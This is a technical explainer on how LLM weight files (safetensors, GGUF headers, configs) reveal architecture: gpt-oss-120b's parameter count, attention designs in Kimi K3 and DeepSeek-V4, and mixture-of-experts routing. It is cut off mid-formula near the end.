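# What a Language Model's Weight Files Reveal About Its Architecture and Number Formats

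## What weight files contain, and how a model's size is read from them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its abilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's training software adjusts repeatedly until the predictions are good. When training ends, the developer saves these numbers to disk as a set of files called a checkpoint. Anyone with the checkpoint and software that does the right arithmetic with it can run the model.

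Some developers publish their checkpoints for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access. In both cases, the files store the weights in arrays called tensors, each with a shape, a number format and usually a name. These follow the model's design so closely that a reader can work out the number of layers, their width and the total number of parameters, often without looking at the weights themselves.

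### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, is a good example to follow because OpenAI published both its files and its parameter counts, so a reader can check the counts against the files.

A transformer works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with an ID number. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 201,088 entries in gpt-oss-120b, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model first turns each ID into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, by looking up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. Each row has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b. This length is called the hidden size, and each token's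 vector has this length whenever it passes from one layer to the next.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them here. A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix converts the result back to the hidden size. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and designs differ in how much the heads share keys and values.

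The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the hidden size. Like many recent models, gpt-oss-120b replaces this single block with a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the four highest-scoring experts process that token.

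A normalization step rescales the vector before each part processes it, and each part adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

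Most of these steps are matrix multiplications, and a matrix's dimensions must match the lengths of its input and output vectors. A matrix that takes in 2,880 numbers and puts out 4,096 must have 2,880 × 4,096 entries, and if the layer has a bias (a vector it adds after multiplying), the bias must have 4,096. The shapes of the stored tensors therefore reveal the model's dimensions, unless the developer repacked the tensors first.

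### What a checkpoint stores

Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of open-weight models, maintains safetensors, a widely used format for checkpoints. According to its documentation, *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file hold a number, N, and the next N bytes are the header, which is readable text in JSON notation. The header lists each tensor's name, data type, and shape, along with two offsets that mark where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values, with no gaps between them.

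Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The tensor's name is `h.10.ln_1.weight`. Its type is F32 (32-bit floating point), its shape is [768], and its offsets are 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. The offsets are 3,072 bytes apart, which is exactly the space that 768 four-byte numbers need. A reader who knows the field's naming conventions can tell from this entry that GPT-2 has at least eleven layers, since the numbering starts at zero, that it normalizes its vectors inside each layer ("ln" is layer normalization), and that its hidden size is 768.

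None of this requires downloading the weights. The same page has a short script that requests the first 8 bytes of a file from a server, reads N from them, and then requests only the header. Hugging Face's website uses this method to display information about the models it hosts. Another Hugging Face page, *Safetensors*, demonstrates partial loading with an embedding tensor, and its code reads the vocabulary size and hidden size from the tensor's shape.

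Large checkpoints are split into several files, called shards. The listing for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* has seven shards totaling about 65 gigabytes, a 377-byte config, and a 37.8-kilobyte index that maps tensor names to shards.

Before safetensors, people who used PyTorch, the main software library for training these models, mostly exchanged weights as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general format for saved objects, and loading a pickle file can run code that a stranger put in it. Hugging Face designed safetensors to prevent this. A safetensors file holds only tensors and optional text notes, so it also can't carry the program that runs the model.

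Multiplying the dimensions of each tensor in a header and adding the results gives the number of stored values. This is usually the parameter count, but it is too high if the file also stores values that aren't learned. *Metadata Parsing* reports 137,022,720 values for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124,439,808 learned parameters. The other 12,582,912 values come from the 12 layers, each of which stores a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. *Metadata Parsing* also lists GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers and 184,549,376 one-byte values, which are masks too (44 layers × 2,048 × 2,048). Their data type hints that they aren't parameters, but in GPT-2's file a reader needs the tensor names to identify the masks.

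People who run models on their own computers often use a different format, GGUF, from the ggml software library. A GGUF file also lists each tensor's name, dimensions, type and offset. Before that list, it has a set of labelled settings, so a single file is enough to load the model. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has standard labels for the hidden size (`embedding_length`) and the number of layers (`block_count`), attention heads, experts and experts used for each token. Ollama's *qwen3.5:35b* page displays metadata for one such file, a version of Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The metadata includes 40 blocks, an embedding length of 2,048 and 256 experts.

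GGUF requires every model to set `general.architecture`, a short label such as `llama` or `falcon`. The project's older formats had no such label, so a program could not identify the architecture of a file it opened, and ggml gives this as one reason for replacing them. But the label only helps a program that already contains code for that architecture. The specification lists storing the sequence of operations in the file as a future extension.

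### Four levels of access

How much a person can learn from a model's files depends on whether the tensors come alone, with names, with a config, or with the code that runs them.

Someone who had the arrays of gpt-oss-120b without their names could work out only part of the model's structure from their shapes. The two arrays of 201,088 by 2,880 must be the embedding matrix and the output matrix, though their shape doesn't show which is which. The 36 arrays of 4,096 by 2,880 suggest 36 layers. In each layer, the key matrix and the value matrix are both 512 by 2,880, and the router is 128 by 2,880, the same shape as an array of expert biases that has nothing to do with routing. To tell arrays with the same shape apart, a person would have to study the numbers in them, or try the possible arrangements until the model produced sensible text.

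A tensor's name can identify its role and layer. A tensor with `layers.7.self_attn.k_proj.weight` in its name is the key matrix of the eighth layer. But naming conventions differ. GGUF's recommended name for the same kind of matrix is `blk.N.attn_k`, where N is the layer number. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, replaces `self_attn` with `attn` when it loads gpt-oss. A developer worried about theft could also give every tensor a meaningless name without reducing the model's performance.

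A config adds the settings that a program needs to assemble the tensors. OpenAI's original config for gpt-oss-120b, which Hugging Face's *AlphaMind / original /config.json* reproduces, has 16 settings in 377 bytes. Several can also be read from the tensors' shapes, such as the hidden size, the vocabulary size and the number of experts. Others don't affect any shape, such as `experts_per_token`, which is 4. The same tensors would load with a value of 2 or 8, but the model would behave differently.

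Inference code, the program that runs the trained model, supplies the order of operations, so a person who has it can run the model without guessing. For example, OpenAI's config sets `sliding_window` to 128, which limits how far back attention reaches, but doesn't specify which layers have the limit. A line of the reference code, which Oakland University's *GPT-OSS* reprints with notes, applies the limit to every other layer, starting with the first.

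OpenAI published all of it for gpt-oss. Someone who copied files from a company that keeps its models private could be at any of the four levels, depending on which directories they reached.

### Counting gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in a 4-bit format that packs two numbers into each byte, so the tensor shapes in that checkpoint must be adjusted for the packing before they give a parameter count. Counting is easier in BF16, a 16-bit format in which every parameter has its own entry. NVIDIA tested software that converts the model between formats, and its *GPT OSS 120B* lists 615 tensors with 116,829,156,672 parameters in 73 files for the BF16 version.

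The count of 615 tensors reflects the model's structure. Model code on Hugging Face shows 17 tensors in each layer, if all the experts in a layer share one array, so 36 layers have 612. The other three are the embedding matrix, the output matrix and a normalization vector between the final layer and the output matrix.

The model has 64 query heads, each 64 numbers wide, so the query width is 64 × 64 = 4,096. It has only eight key heads and eight value heads, so the key and value widths are each 8 × 64 = 512. Each expert's first matrix is 5,760 wide, twice the expert width, because it produces two vectors of 2,880 numbers, which the expert then multiplies together entry by entry.

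| Tensors in one layer | Shapes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix and bias | 4,096 × 2,880 and 4,096 | 11,800,576 |
| Key matrix and bias | 512 × 2,880 and 512 | 1,475,072 |
| Value matrix and bias | 512 × 2,880 and 512 | 1,475,072 |
| Attention output matrix and bias | 2,880 × 4,096 and 2,880 | 11,799,360 |
| Attention sinks (one number per head, which allows a head to attend to nothing) | 64 | 64 |
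| Two normalization vectors | 2,880 each | 5,760 |
| Router matrix and bias | 128 × 2,880 and 128 | 368,768 |
| First matrices of the experts, and biases | 128 × 2,880 × 5,760 and 128 × 5,760 | 2,124,103,680 |
| Second matrices of the experts, and biases | 128 × 2,880 × 2,880 and 128 × 2,880 | 1,062,051,840 |
| One layer, 17 tensors | | 3,213,080,192 |

Multiplying by 36 gives 115,670,886,912 parameters in the layers. The embedding matrix has 201,088 × 2,880 = 579,133,440 entries, and the output matrix has the same number. With the final normalization vector, the sum is:

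115,670,886,912 + 2 × 579,133,440 + 2,880 = 116,829,156,672

This total matches NVIDIA's figure to the last digit, which is precise enough to rule out two details in the Oakland University slides. The notes in the slides describe the router as having no bias, but leaving that bias out would lower the total by 128 numbers in each of 36 layers, or 4,608 altogether, which is about four parts in a hundred million. The code, as printed on the slides, would also give the output matrix a bias by PyTorch's default, which would raise the total by 201,088. The router therefore has a bias and the output matrix doesn't.

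The number of tensors is much less informative than the number of parameters, because it depends on how the parameters are grouped into tensors. The modified code on Hugging Face gives every expert its own matrices, and a checkpoint in that layout would have 525 tensors per layer and 18,903 in all. OpenAI's reference code joins the query, key and value matrices into one with 5,120 rows, and its layout has 13 tensors per layer and 471 in all. The model has the same 116,829,156,672 parameters in every case.

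OpenAI's model card breaks the total into three parts: 114.71 billion parameters in the feed-forward blocks, 0.96 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion in the embedding and output matrices. The tensor shapes give the same three figures. The experts make up 98 percent of the parameters, so counting only their weights gives a good estimate of the total. Each expert has about 3 × 2,880² weights, and 36 × 128 experts of that size come to 114.7 billion, within two percent of the true total.

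The sister model gpt-oss-20b provides a second check. It has 24 layers and 32 experts per layer, and its other dimensions are the same. With those two numbers, the calculation gives 20,914,757,184 parameters, which matches OpenAI's published figure of 20.91 billion.

### Active parameters

The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model determines how much memory it takes up. The amount of arithmetic it does for each token depends on the smaller number of active parameters, because the model doesn't use most of its experts for any given token.

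Each expert in gpt-oss-120b has 24,891,840 parameters, including biases, so the four that process a token in each layer have 99,567,360. The attention tensors add 26,550,144 per layer and the normalization vectors add 5,760. All 368,768 router parameters count too, because the router scores all 128 experts before four are selected. The total is 126,492,032 parameters per layer and 4,553,713,152 across 36 layers.

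What to do about the embedding and output matrices is a matter of convention. OpenAI counts the output matrix as active and leaves the embedding matrix out. There is a good reason to treat them differently even though they have the same shape. The embedding matrix is a lookup table, and for each token the model reads one row of 2,880 numbers and ignores the other 201,087. To produce a new token, though, it has to multiply by the whole output matrix, because every entry in the vocabulary needs a score. Under this rule the active count is:

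4,553,713,152 + 579,133,440 + 2,880 = 5,132,849,472

OpenAI's figure is 5.13 billion, or 4.4 percent of the total.

Others count active parameters differently, sometimes within a single page. NVIDIA's catalogue page *GPT-OSS-120B* lists 5.1 billion in its overview and 5.7 billion further down. NVIDIA doesn't explain the second figure, but it probably includes the embedding matrix, which brings the total to 5.71 billion. Leaving out both the embedding and output matrices gives 4.55 billion. The highest figure is a quarter larger than the lowest, so a comparison of two developers' counts can easily be off by that much.

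Unlike the total, the active count also depends on the 4 in the config. If that setting were 8, the same tensors would make a model with 8.7 billion active parameters.

### Architecture and recipe

Everything in this calculation belongs to the model's architecture, meaning the computation it performs: how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which operations they apply in what order. The architecture is separate from the learned numbers that fill the tensors and from what people in the field often call the recipe, which is everything the developer used to produce those numbers. The recipe includes the training data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and its schedule, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the experiments that led the developer to these choices.

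Someone who has only a model's architecture still has to train the model. In one software test, NVIDIA built gpt-oss-120b with random weights and trained it for 100 steps, using its own data and 64 H100 chips. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell from 10.91 to 5.83. The test was meant to confirm that training runs properly, and it did. At the recorded speed it took about 30 chip-hours, compared with 2.1 million for OpenAI's training run of the same architecture.

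OpenAI says little about what happened in those 2.1 million hours. The model card describes a text dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, coding and general knowledge, a filter for hazardous biological material, and reinforcement learning similar to what OpenAI used for an earlier model, o3. NVIDIA's catalogue entry lists training data collection as "Undisclosed". Someone who wanted to repeat the training would know every dimension of the model but very little about what data to use.

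A published checkpoint holds what a user needs to run the model. Developers also save fuller checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a failure. The ones from NVIDIA's test include the state of the training process and a file with the run's settings. NVIDIA's command for that run set the learning rate, the warm-up period and the location of the dataset. A thief who got a developer's working checkpoints could therefore get part of the training recipe as well as the model, though knowing the dataset's location wouldn't give them the data.

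Some people who study these models closely suspect that architecture is not the main source of improvement. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka used OpenAI's code and reports to compare each part of gpt-oss with GPT-2 and with Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He found little in the design that other developers weren't already using, and he suggested that most gains probably come from data and from changes to algorithms. He called this explanation "pure speculation". It deserves little weight because he had no access to the experiments that would settle it, and a model that OpenAI chose to give away may not contain the company's best ideas.

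Anyone who obtains a private model's weights can run the model, which is valuable whatever its design. The design has separate value, because a competitor could use it to build the next model. How much of a leading developer's advantage the competitor would gain from the design depends on how much of the architecture the files show, how much of it other developers have already published, and how much of the gap between a leading model and the rest comes from architecture.

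## How attention design shows in the files

Attention tensors hold less than one percent of gpt-oss-120b's parameters, but attention is the part of a transformer whose compute and memory use grow with the length of the text. Developers have designed several more efficient versions, mainly so that models can handle long documents and agent sessions. Most of these designs add tensors, remove them or change their shapes, so the files usually show which one a layer uses. Some related settings appear only in the config.

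### The formula and the cache

SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an article by the makers of a program for serving models, breaks attention into three steps. For one head, let q be the current token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ the key and value of token i, and d the length of the query:

scoreᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ

The sums cover the current token and every earlier one. The second step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

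The model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens again each time it produces a new one. Serving software therefore keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, and doesn't recompute them. The cache exists only while the model runs, so no checkpoint contains it, but its size follows from the model's dimensions:

numbers per token and layer = 2 × key-value heads × head width

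The 2 stands for one key and one value. Multiplying by the number of layers, the number of tokens and the bytes per number gives the total.

In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value, so the three matrices normally have the same number of rows. gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads and uses grouped-query attention (GQA), with each group of eight query heads sharing one key head and one value head. With eight key-value heads of width 64, it caches 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head attention would require 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192.

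In a model that uses GQA, the query matrix has more rows than the key and value matrices. In gpt-oss-120b, the query matrix has 4,096 rows and the key and value matrices have 512 each, so each group has 8 query heads. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, with 16-bit numbers and full attention in all 36 layers, the key-value cache would take 9.7 gigabytes. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 77 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the 80-gigabyte chip that OpenAI wanted the model to fit on.

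### Sliding windows

The actual cache is about half of that 9.7 gigabytes, because half of the layers use a sliding window. Attention in those layers reaches back 128 tokens, so the software can discard anything older. At 131,072 tokens, the 18 windowed layers need 4.7 megabytes in total, and the 18 full layers need 4.8 gigabytes.

The tensors don't show whether a layer uses windowed or full attention. A window changes which tokens the attention sums cover, but not the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. In gpt-oss-120b, a windowed layer has the same 17 tensors as a full layer, with the same shapes.

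### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an ordinary head must give its full weight to some set of tokens even if none of them is relevant. OpenAI's remedy was to give every head in gpt-oss one learned number, s, which adds a term to the denominator:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ) + exp(s))

Suppose a head attends to three tokens that all score 0. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. If s is 2, exp(s) is about 7.4 and each weight drops to 0.10, so the three add up to 0.29. The remaining 0.71 goes to the sink, which has no value vector and so contributes nothing to the output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) calls this a "skip" option.

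*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator. A constant would not appear in a checkpoint, but OpenAI made the number learnable, so each layer has a vector of 64 sinks, for a total of 2,304 in the model. The sinks save no memory, but they help someone reading the files find the number of heads and the head width, which can't be determined from the query matrix alone. The vector has one entry per query head, so there are 64 heads, and dividing the query matrix's 4,096 rows by 64 gives a head width of 64.

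### Latent attention in Kimi K3

GQA shrinks the cache by having fewer keys and values. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores all the keys and values in compressed form. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) credits MLA to DeepSeek's V2 model.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses both MLA and a much newer kind of attention, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, a hidden size of 7,168, 96 attention heads and 93 layers. Of these layers, 24 use a gated form of MLA and 69 use KDA.

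*Kimi K3*, a reference page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the config values, which determine the shapes of the MLA tensors. One matrix, 576 × 7,168, compresses each token's vector to 576 numbers. Another, 24,576 × 512, expands 512 of those into 96 keys and 96 values, each 128 wide. The other 64 numbers go unchanged to every head. DeepSeek used them to carry position information, but K3 keeps the space without encoding position in it. Queries also pass through a bottleneck, from 7,168 numbers down to 1,536 and then up to 18,432.

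These narrow middle dimensions are characteristic of MLA. A reader who finds a key-value matrix with 576 rows, followed by one with 512 columns and many thousands of rows, can be fairly sure the model uses MLA, even without the tensor names.

Only the 576 numbers go into the cache. At two bytes each, they take 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, which matches the 1.125 kilobytes that SGLang gives. Full keys and values for 96 heads would take 2 × 96 × 128 = 24,576 numbers, about 43 times as many. K3 also caches fewer numbers per layer than gpt-oss-120b, which caches 1,024 despite its much smaller hidden size.

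The software can avoid expanding the whole cache again for every new token by reordering the multiplication. If a key is k = Wc, where c is the stored vector and W is the part of the expansion matrix that produces keys, then q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c for a query q. The software multiplies the query by Wᵀ once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. A similar step at the end handles the values. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a longer article from the same firm, points out that this reordering saves work when the model generates text but adds work when it processes a prompt, which makes it a poor fit for agents that process far more text than they generate.

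"Gated" means that the layer multiplies its attention output Y, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from its input X. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) writes this as Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range. W is an additional tensor, so the gate is visible in the checkpoint. Gate values near zero let a head contribute almost nothing, which is also one function of a sink. In experiments the paper describes, gating cut the share of attention going to a text's first token from 47 percent to under 5 percent.

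### Linear attention in Kimi K3

In K3's other 69 layers, each head keeps one matrix of fixed size, S, instead of a cache that grows with the text, and updates it with every token. In the simplest form of linear attention, the layer adds the product of the token's key and value to S, and later multiplies S by a query to read from it. This update never removes old values. In SGLang's example, if the same key comes with the value 1 and later with the value 4, a query for that key gets 5.

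KDA corrects the old value and also lets old material fade. For a key k and value v, the update is:

S′ = Diag(α) S

r = S′ᵀ k

S_new = S′ + β k (v − r)ᵀ

The first line multiplies each row of S by its own decay factor, a number between 0 and 1. The second looks up r, the value that S′ returns for this key. The third adds the difference between the new value v and r, scaled by β, which is also between 0 and 1. For a key of length 1, the next lookup returns (1 − β)r + βv. When β is 1, the new value replaces the old one, so a query in SGLang's example returns 4.

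An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, used the same correction but only one decay factor per head. KDA has one for every row, so a head can keep some of its contents for a long time while the rest fades. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some evidence that this helps. In its experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

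S itself isn't in the checkpoint, but the parts that update it are. SemiAnalysis lists them: projections and short convolutions for queries, keys and values, a projection for each of α and β, a per-head normalization, an output gate and an output matrix. The short convolutions mix each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. With 96 heads of width 128, the config's settings imply these shapes:

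| Part of the layer | KDA | Gated MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 12,288 × 7,168 | 1,536 × 7,168, then 18,432 × 1,536 |
| Keys and values | two matrices of 12,288 × 7,168 | 576 × 7,168, then 24,576 × 512 |
| Short convolutions | three, each with 12,288 × 4 weights | none |
| Decay factors (α) | a pair of matrices with a narrow middle, ending in 12,288 rows | none |
| Write strength (β) | 96 × 7,168 | none |
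| Output gate | 12,288 × 7,168 | one extra matrix |
| Output matrix | 7,168 × 12,288 | 7,168 × 12,288 |
| Kept in memory at run time | 1,572,864 numbers, whatever the length | 576 numbers per token |

The convolutions are the easiest sign to spot because they have a dimension of 4, which nothing in the MLA layers has. The decay projection distinguishes KDA from Gated DeltaNet, whose decay projection would need only 96 rows, one for each head.

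The two kinds of layer have very different tensors, so the files also show their order. K3's config puts MLA at every fourth layer from 4 to 92, and also at layer 93. Someone without the config could work out the same list from the layer numbers in the tensor names, though these usually count from zero, so the first MLA layer would be numbered 3.

Each head's fixed matrix S is 128 × 128, so a KDA layer's 96 heads store 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, which take 6.3 megabytes at four bytes each. An MLA layer uses less than that until the text reaches 5,461 tokens, but at K3's limit of 1,048,576 tokens it needs 192 times as much. All 69 KDA layers together need 434 megabytes, which agrees with SGLang's figure of about 54 megabytes on each of eight chips. SGLang puts the cache of the 24 MLA layers at about 27 kilobytes per token, and estimates that a million tokens would take about 105 gigabytes if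 all 93 layers used MLA.

In practice the memory saving is somewhat smaller. When many requests start with the same text, a server can reuse stored keys and values up to the point where the requests diverge. A KDA layer overwrites S at each token, so the server has to store copies of S along the way to allow similar reuse. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM stores one copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, so memory still grows slowly with length.

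The fixed size also limits what S can hold. A 128-dimensional space fits only 128 keys at right angles to one another, and once a head stores more, some lookups return a mixture of stored values. This is a good reason to keep full attention in some layers. Moonshot chose three KDA layers for each MLA layer after experiments with a smaller model, Kimi Linear.

### Sparse attention and Kimi K3.1 Pro

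Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 gated MLA layers with gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

DSA adds a small component, the lightning indexer, that picks out which earlier tokens are worth attending to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score that a query token t gives to an earlier token s:

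score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here j runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has a short query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ that depend on token t, and kₛ is a short key for token s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer selects the highest-scoring tokens and runs normal attention only on those. K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048, so at 1,048,576 tokens its main attention covers one token in 512.

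DSA therefore saves computation but not memory. A token that the indexer passes over now may score highly for the next query, so the cache has to keep every token, along with the indexer's own keys. The indexer also has to score every earlier token. Using few heads and low-precision arithmetic reduces this work, but *IndexCache* (2026) notes that at long lengths it becomes a significant part of the total computation.

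DSA appears in the files as a group of indexer tensors: a matrix for the short queries, one for the short keys and one for the head weights. The layer's other tensors depend on which attention design the developer built DSA on. DeepSeek built it on MLA, by adding the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, and continuing training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes this as the only change to the architecture. SemiAnalysis, however, classed DSA in August 2026 as a design based on GQA, and suspected that Moonshot would eventually replace MLA with something similar. If Moonshot instead did what DeepSeek did, K3.1 Pro's 24 layers still have the 576-row matrix, with indexer tensors beside it, and the cache has become slightly larger. Anyone with the checkpoint can look for these tensors in its header.

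The header would not show how Moonshot trained the indexer. For V3.2, according to *IndexCache*, DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate the attention weights of the full layers, then switched on the selection.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's next model, V4, shortens the cache by merging tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two versions, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both combine two kinds of attention layer. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, then selects which entries to attend to. Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries.

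A CSA layer in V4-Pro works as follows:

1. Two matrices produce two entries of 512 numbers from each token's vector, one for the token's own block of four and one for the next block. Two more matrices produce a score for each of those numbers.
2. To make the compressed entry for a block, the layer takes eight of these entries, four from the block's own tokens and four from the tokens of the block before. It adds a learned bias to each score, depending on the token's place in its block, and applies softmax across the eight, separately for each of the 512 numbers. The weighted sum is the compressed entry.
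3. The indexer compresses the tokens in the same way, into keys of 128 numbers, and scores them with 64 short queries.
4. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. All 128 query heads attend to the same entries, and each entry serves as both key and value.
5. The layer adds uncompressed entries for the last 128 tokens to this set. Without them, a query couldn't reach the other tokens in its own unfinished block. Each head also has a learned sink, with the same formula as in gpt-oss.

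An HCA layer is simpler than a CSA layer. It makes one entry and one set of scores per token, merges blocks of 128 without overlap, and has no indexer. At 1,048,576 tokens, a CSA layer has 262,144 compressed entries and reads 1,024 of them, while an HCA layer has 8,192 and reads them all.

The tensors show whether a layer uses CSA or HCA. Only CSA layers have an indexer. The biases in step 2 depend on a token's place in its block, so they form a table with one row per place, which means 4 rows in a CSA layer and 128 in an HCA layer. The number of rows is the layer's compression rate, so readers can find the rate without the config.

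V4 also replaces the usual single output matrix with two smaller steps. Its 128 heads produce 512 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, and a single matrix from there to the hidden size of 7,168 would have 470 million parameters in every layer. According to Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model instead divides the heads into 16 groups of eight and gives each group its own projection to 1,024 numbers. Another matrix then maps the resulting 16,384 numbers to 7,168. Together, the two steps have 185 million parameters per layer.

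DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Pro does this with more active parameters, 49 billion against 37 billion. For V4-Flash, the estimates are 10 percent and 7 percent. DeepSeek also estimates that the cache is about 2 percent of what a common GQA design with eight key-value heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers would need, which readers can check from the published settings.

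A compressed entry has 64 numbers in 16-bit format and 448 in 8-bit, or 576 bytes. In a CSA layer, an indexer key of 128 four-bit numbers adds 64 bytes, and the sum of 640 bytes covers four tokens, so the layer needs 160 bytes per token. An HCA layer needs 576 / 128 = 4.5. By the layer order in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers:

30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,940 bytes per token

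The GQA design would need 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes in each of 61 layers, or 249,856 bytes in total. The ratio is 2.0 percent, excluding the shared scale factors and the fixed-size 128-token windows. Nearly all of what remains comes from the CSA layers.

A small cache doesn't guarantee that a model uses long text well. Hugging Face reports that in a test where the model must retrieve one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation, V4-Pro's accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and falls to 0.59 at a million. The test doesn't show how much of that drop is due to compression.

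*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, September 2026) describes a model that drops HCA and lets many layers reuse the compressed entries of an earlier layer. Some of these layers still run an indexer to select entries for themselves, and others reuse the selection too. With the main entries stored in 4 bits, the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token for the whole model, about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

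This sharing should be easy to see in a checkpoint, because a layer that uses shared entries doesn't need the matrices that produce them. Some layers would have query matrices and window tensors but no compression tensors, and some of those would also lack an indexer. DeepSeek also removed the position biases from the compression step, which makes the files less informative because the rows of the bias table revealed the compression rate.

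### What only the config shows

A setting shows in the tensors if it changes how many parameters the model has to learn. Many attention settings don't change that number. For example, an indexer produces the same scores whether the layer then keeps 512 entries or 2,048, and the length of a window doesn't affect any matrix.

| Setting | Published values | Trace in the tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Window length | 128 tokens in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 | None |
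| Number of entries the indexer selects | 2,048 in K3.1 Pro, 1,024 in V4-Pro, 512 in V4-Flash | None |
| Lower limit on KDA's decay | −5 in K3, on a logarithmic scale | None |
| Compression rate | 4 and 128 in DeepSeek-V4 | Rows of the bias table in V4, none in V4.1-Flash |
| Order of KDA and MLA layers | 3 to 1 in K3, with an extra MLA layer at the end | Visible from which tensors each layer has |
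| Order of windowed and full layers | Alternating in gpt-oss | None |

The table lists layer order twice, once as visible and once as not, because the files reveal it only when the layers need different tensors, as in K3. The layers in gpt-oss differ only in how far back they attend, so their order doesn't show. In V4-Flash, a reader could identify the first two layers as using only a sliding window because they have no compression tensors, but the window's length would still be missing.

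A config doesn't always show which layers use sliding attention and which use full attention. OpenAI's main config for gpt-oss labels each layer, but the 377-byte config for the original-format weights doesn't, and the code sets the alternation instead.

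## How expert routing shows in the files

The feed-forward tensors of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model include the trained router and show how many experts a layer has, how wide they are, and whether some of them process every token. They usually don't show how many experts the router picks for each token, or what the developer did during training to stop it from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

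### From scores to a weighted sum

The router scores the experts by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest scores and takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

gpt-oss, where k is 4, applies softmax to the selected experts' scores alone:

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + aᵢ

T = the 4 experts with the highest zᵢ

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over T

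output = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over T

Here wᵢ is expert i's row in the router matrix, aᵢ is its entry in the router's bias vector, and Eᵢ(x) is its output. If the four highest scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The scores of the other 124 experts don't affect these weights.

DeepSeek chose a different formula for its V3 model, and many developers have since adopted it, including Moonshot for Kimi K3. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, gives a version with one shared expert, Eₛ, which processes every token:

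sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x)

T = the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

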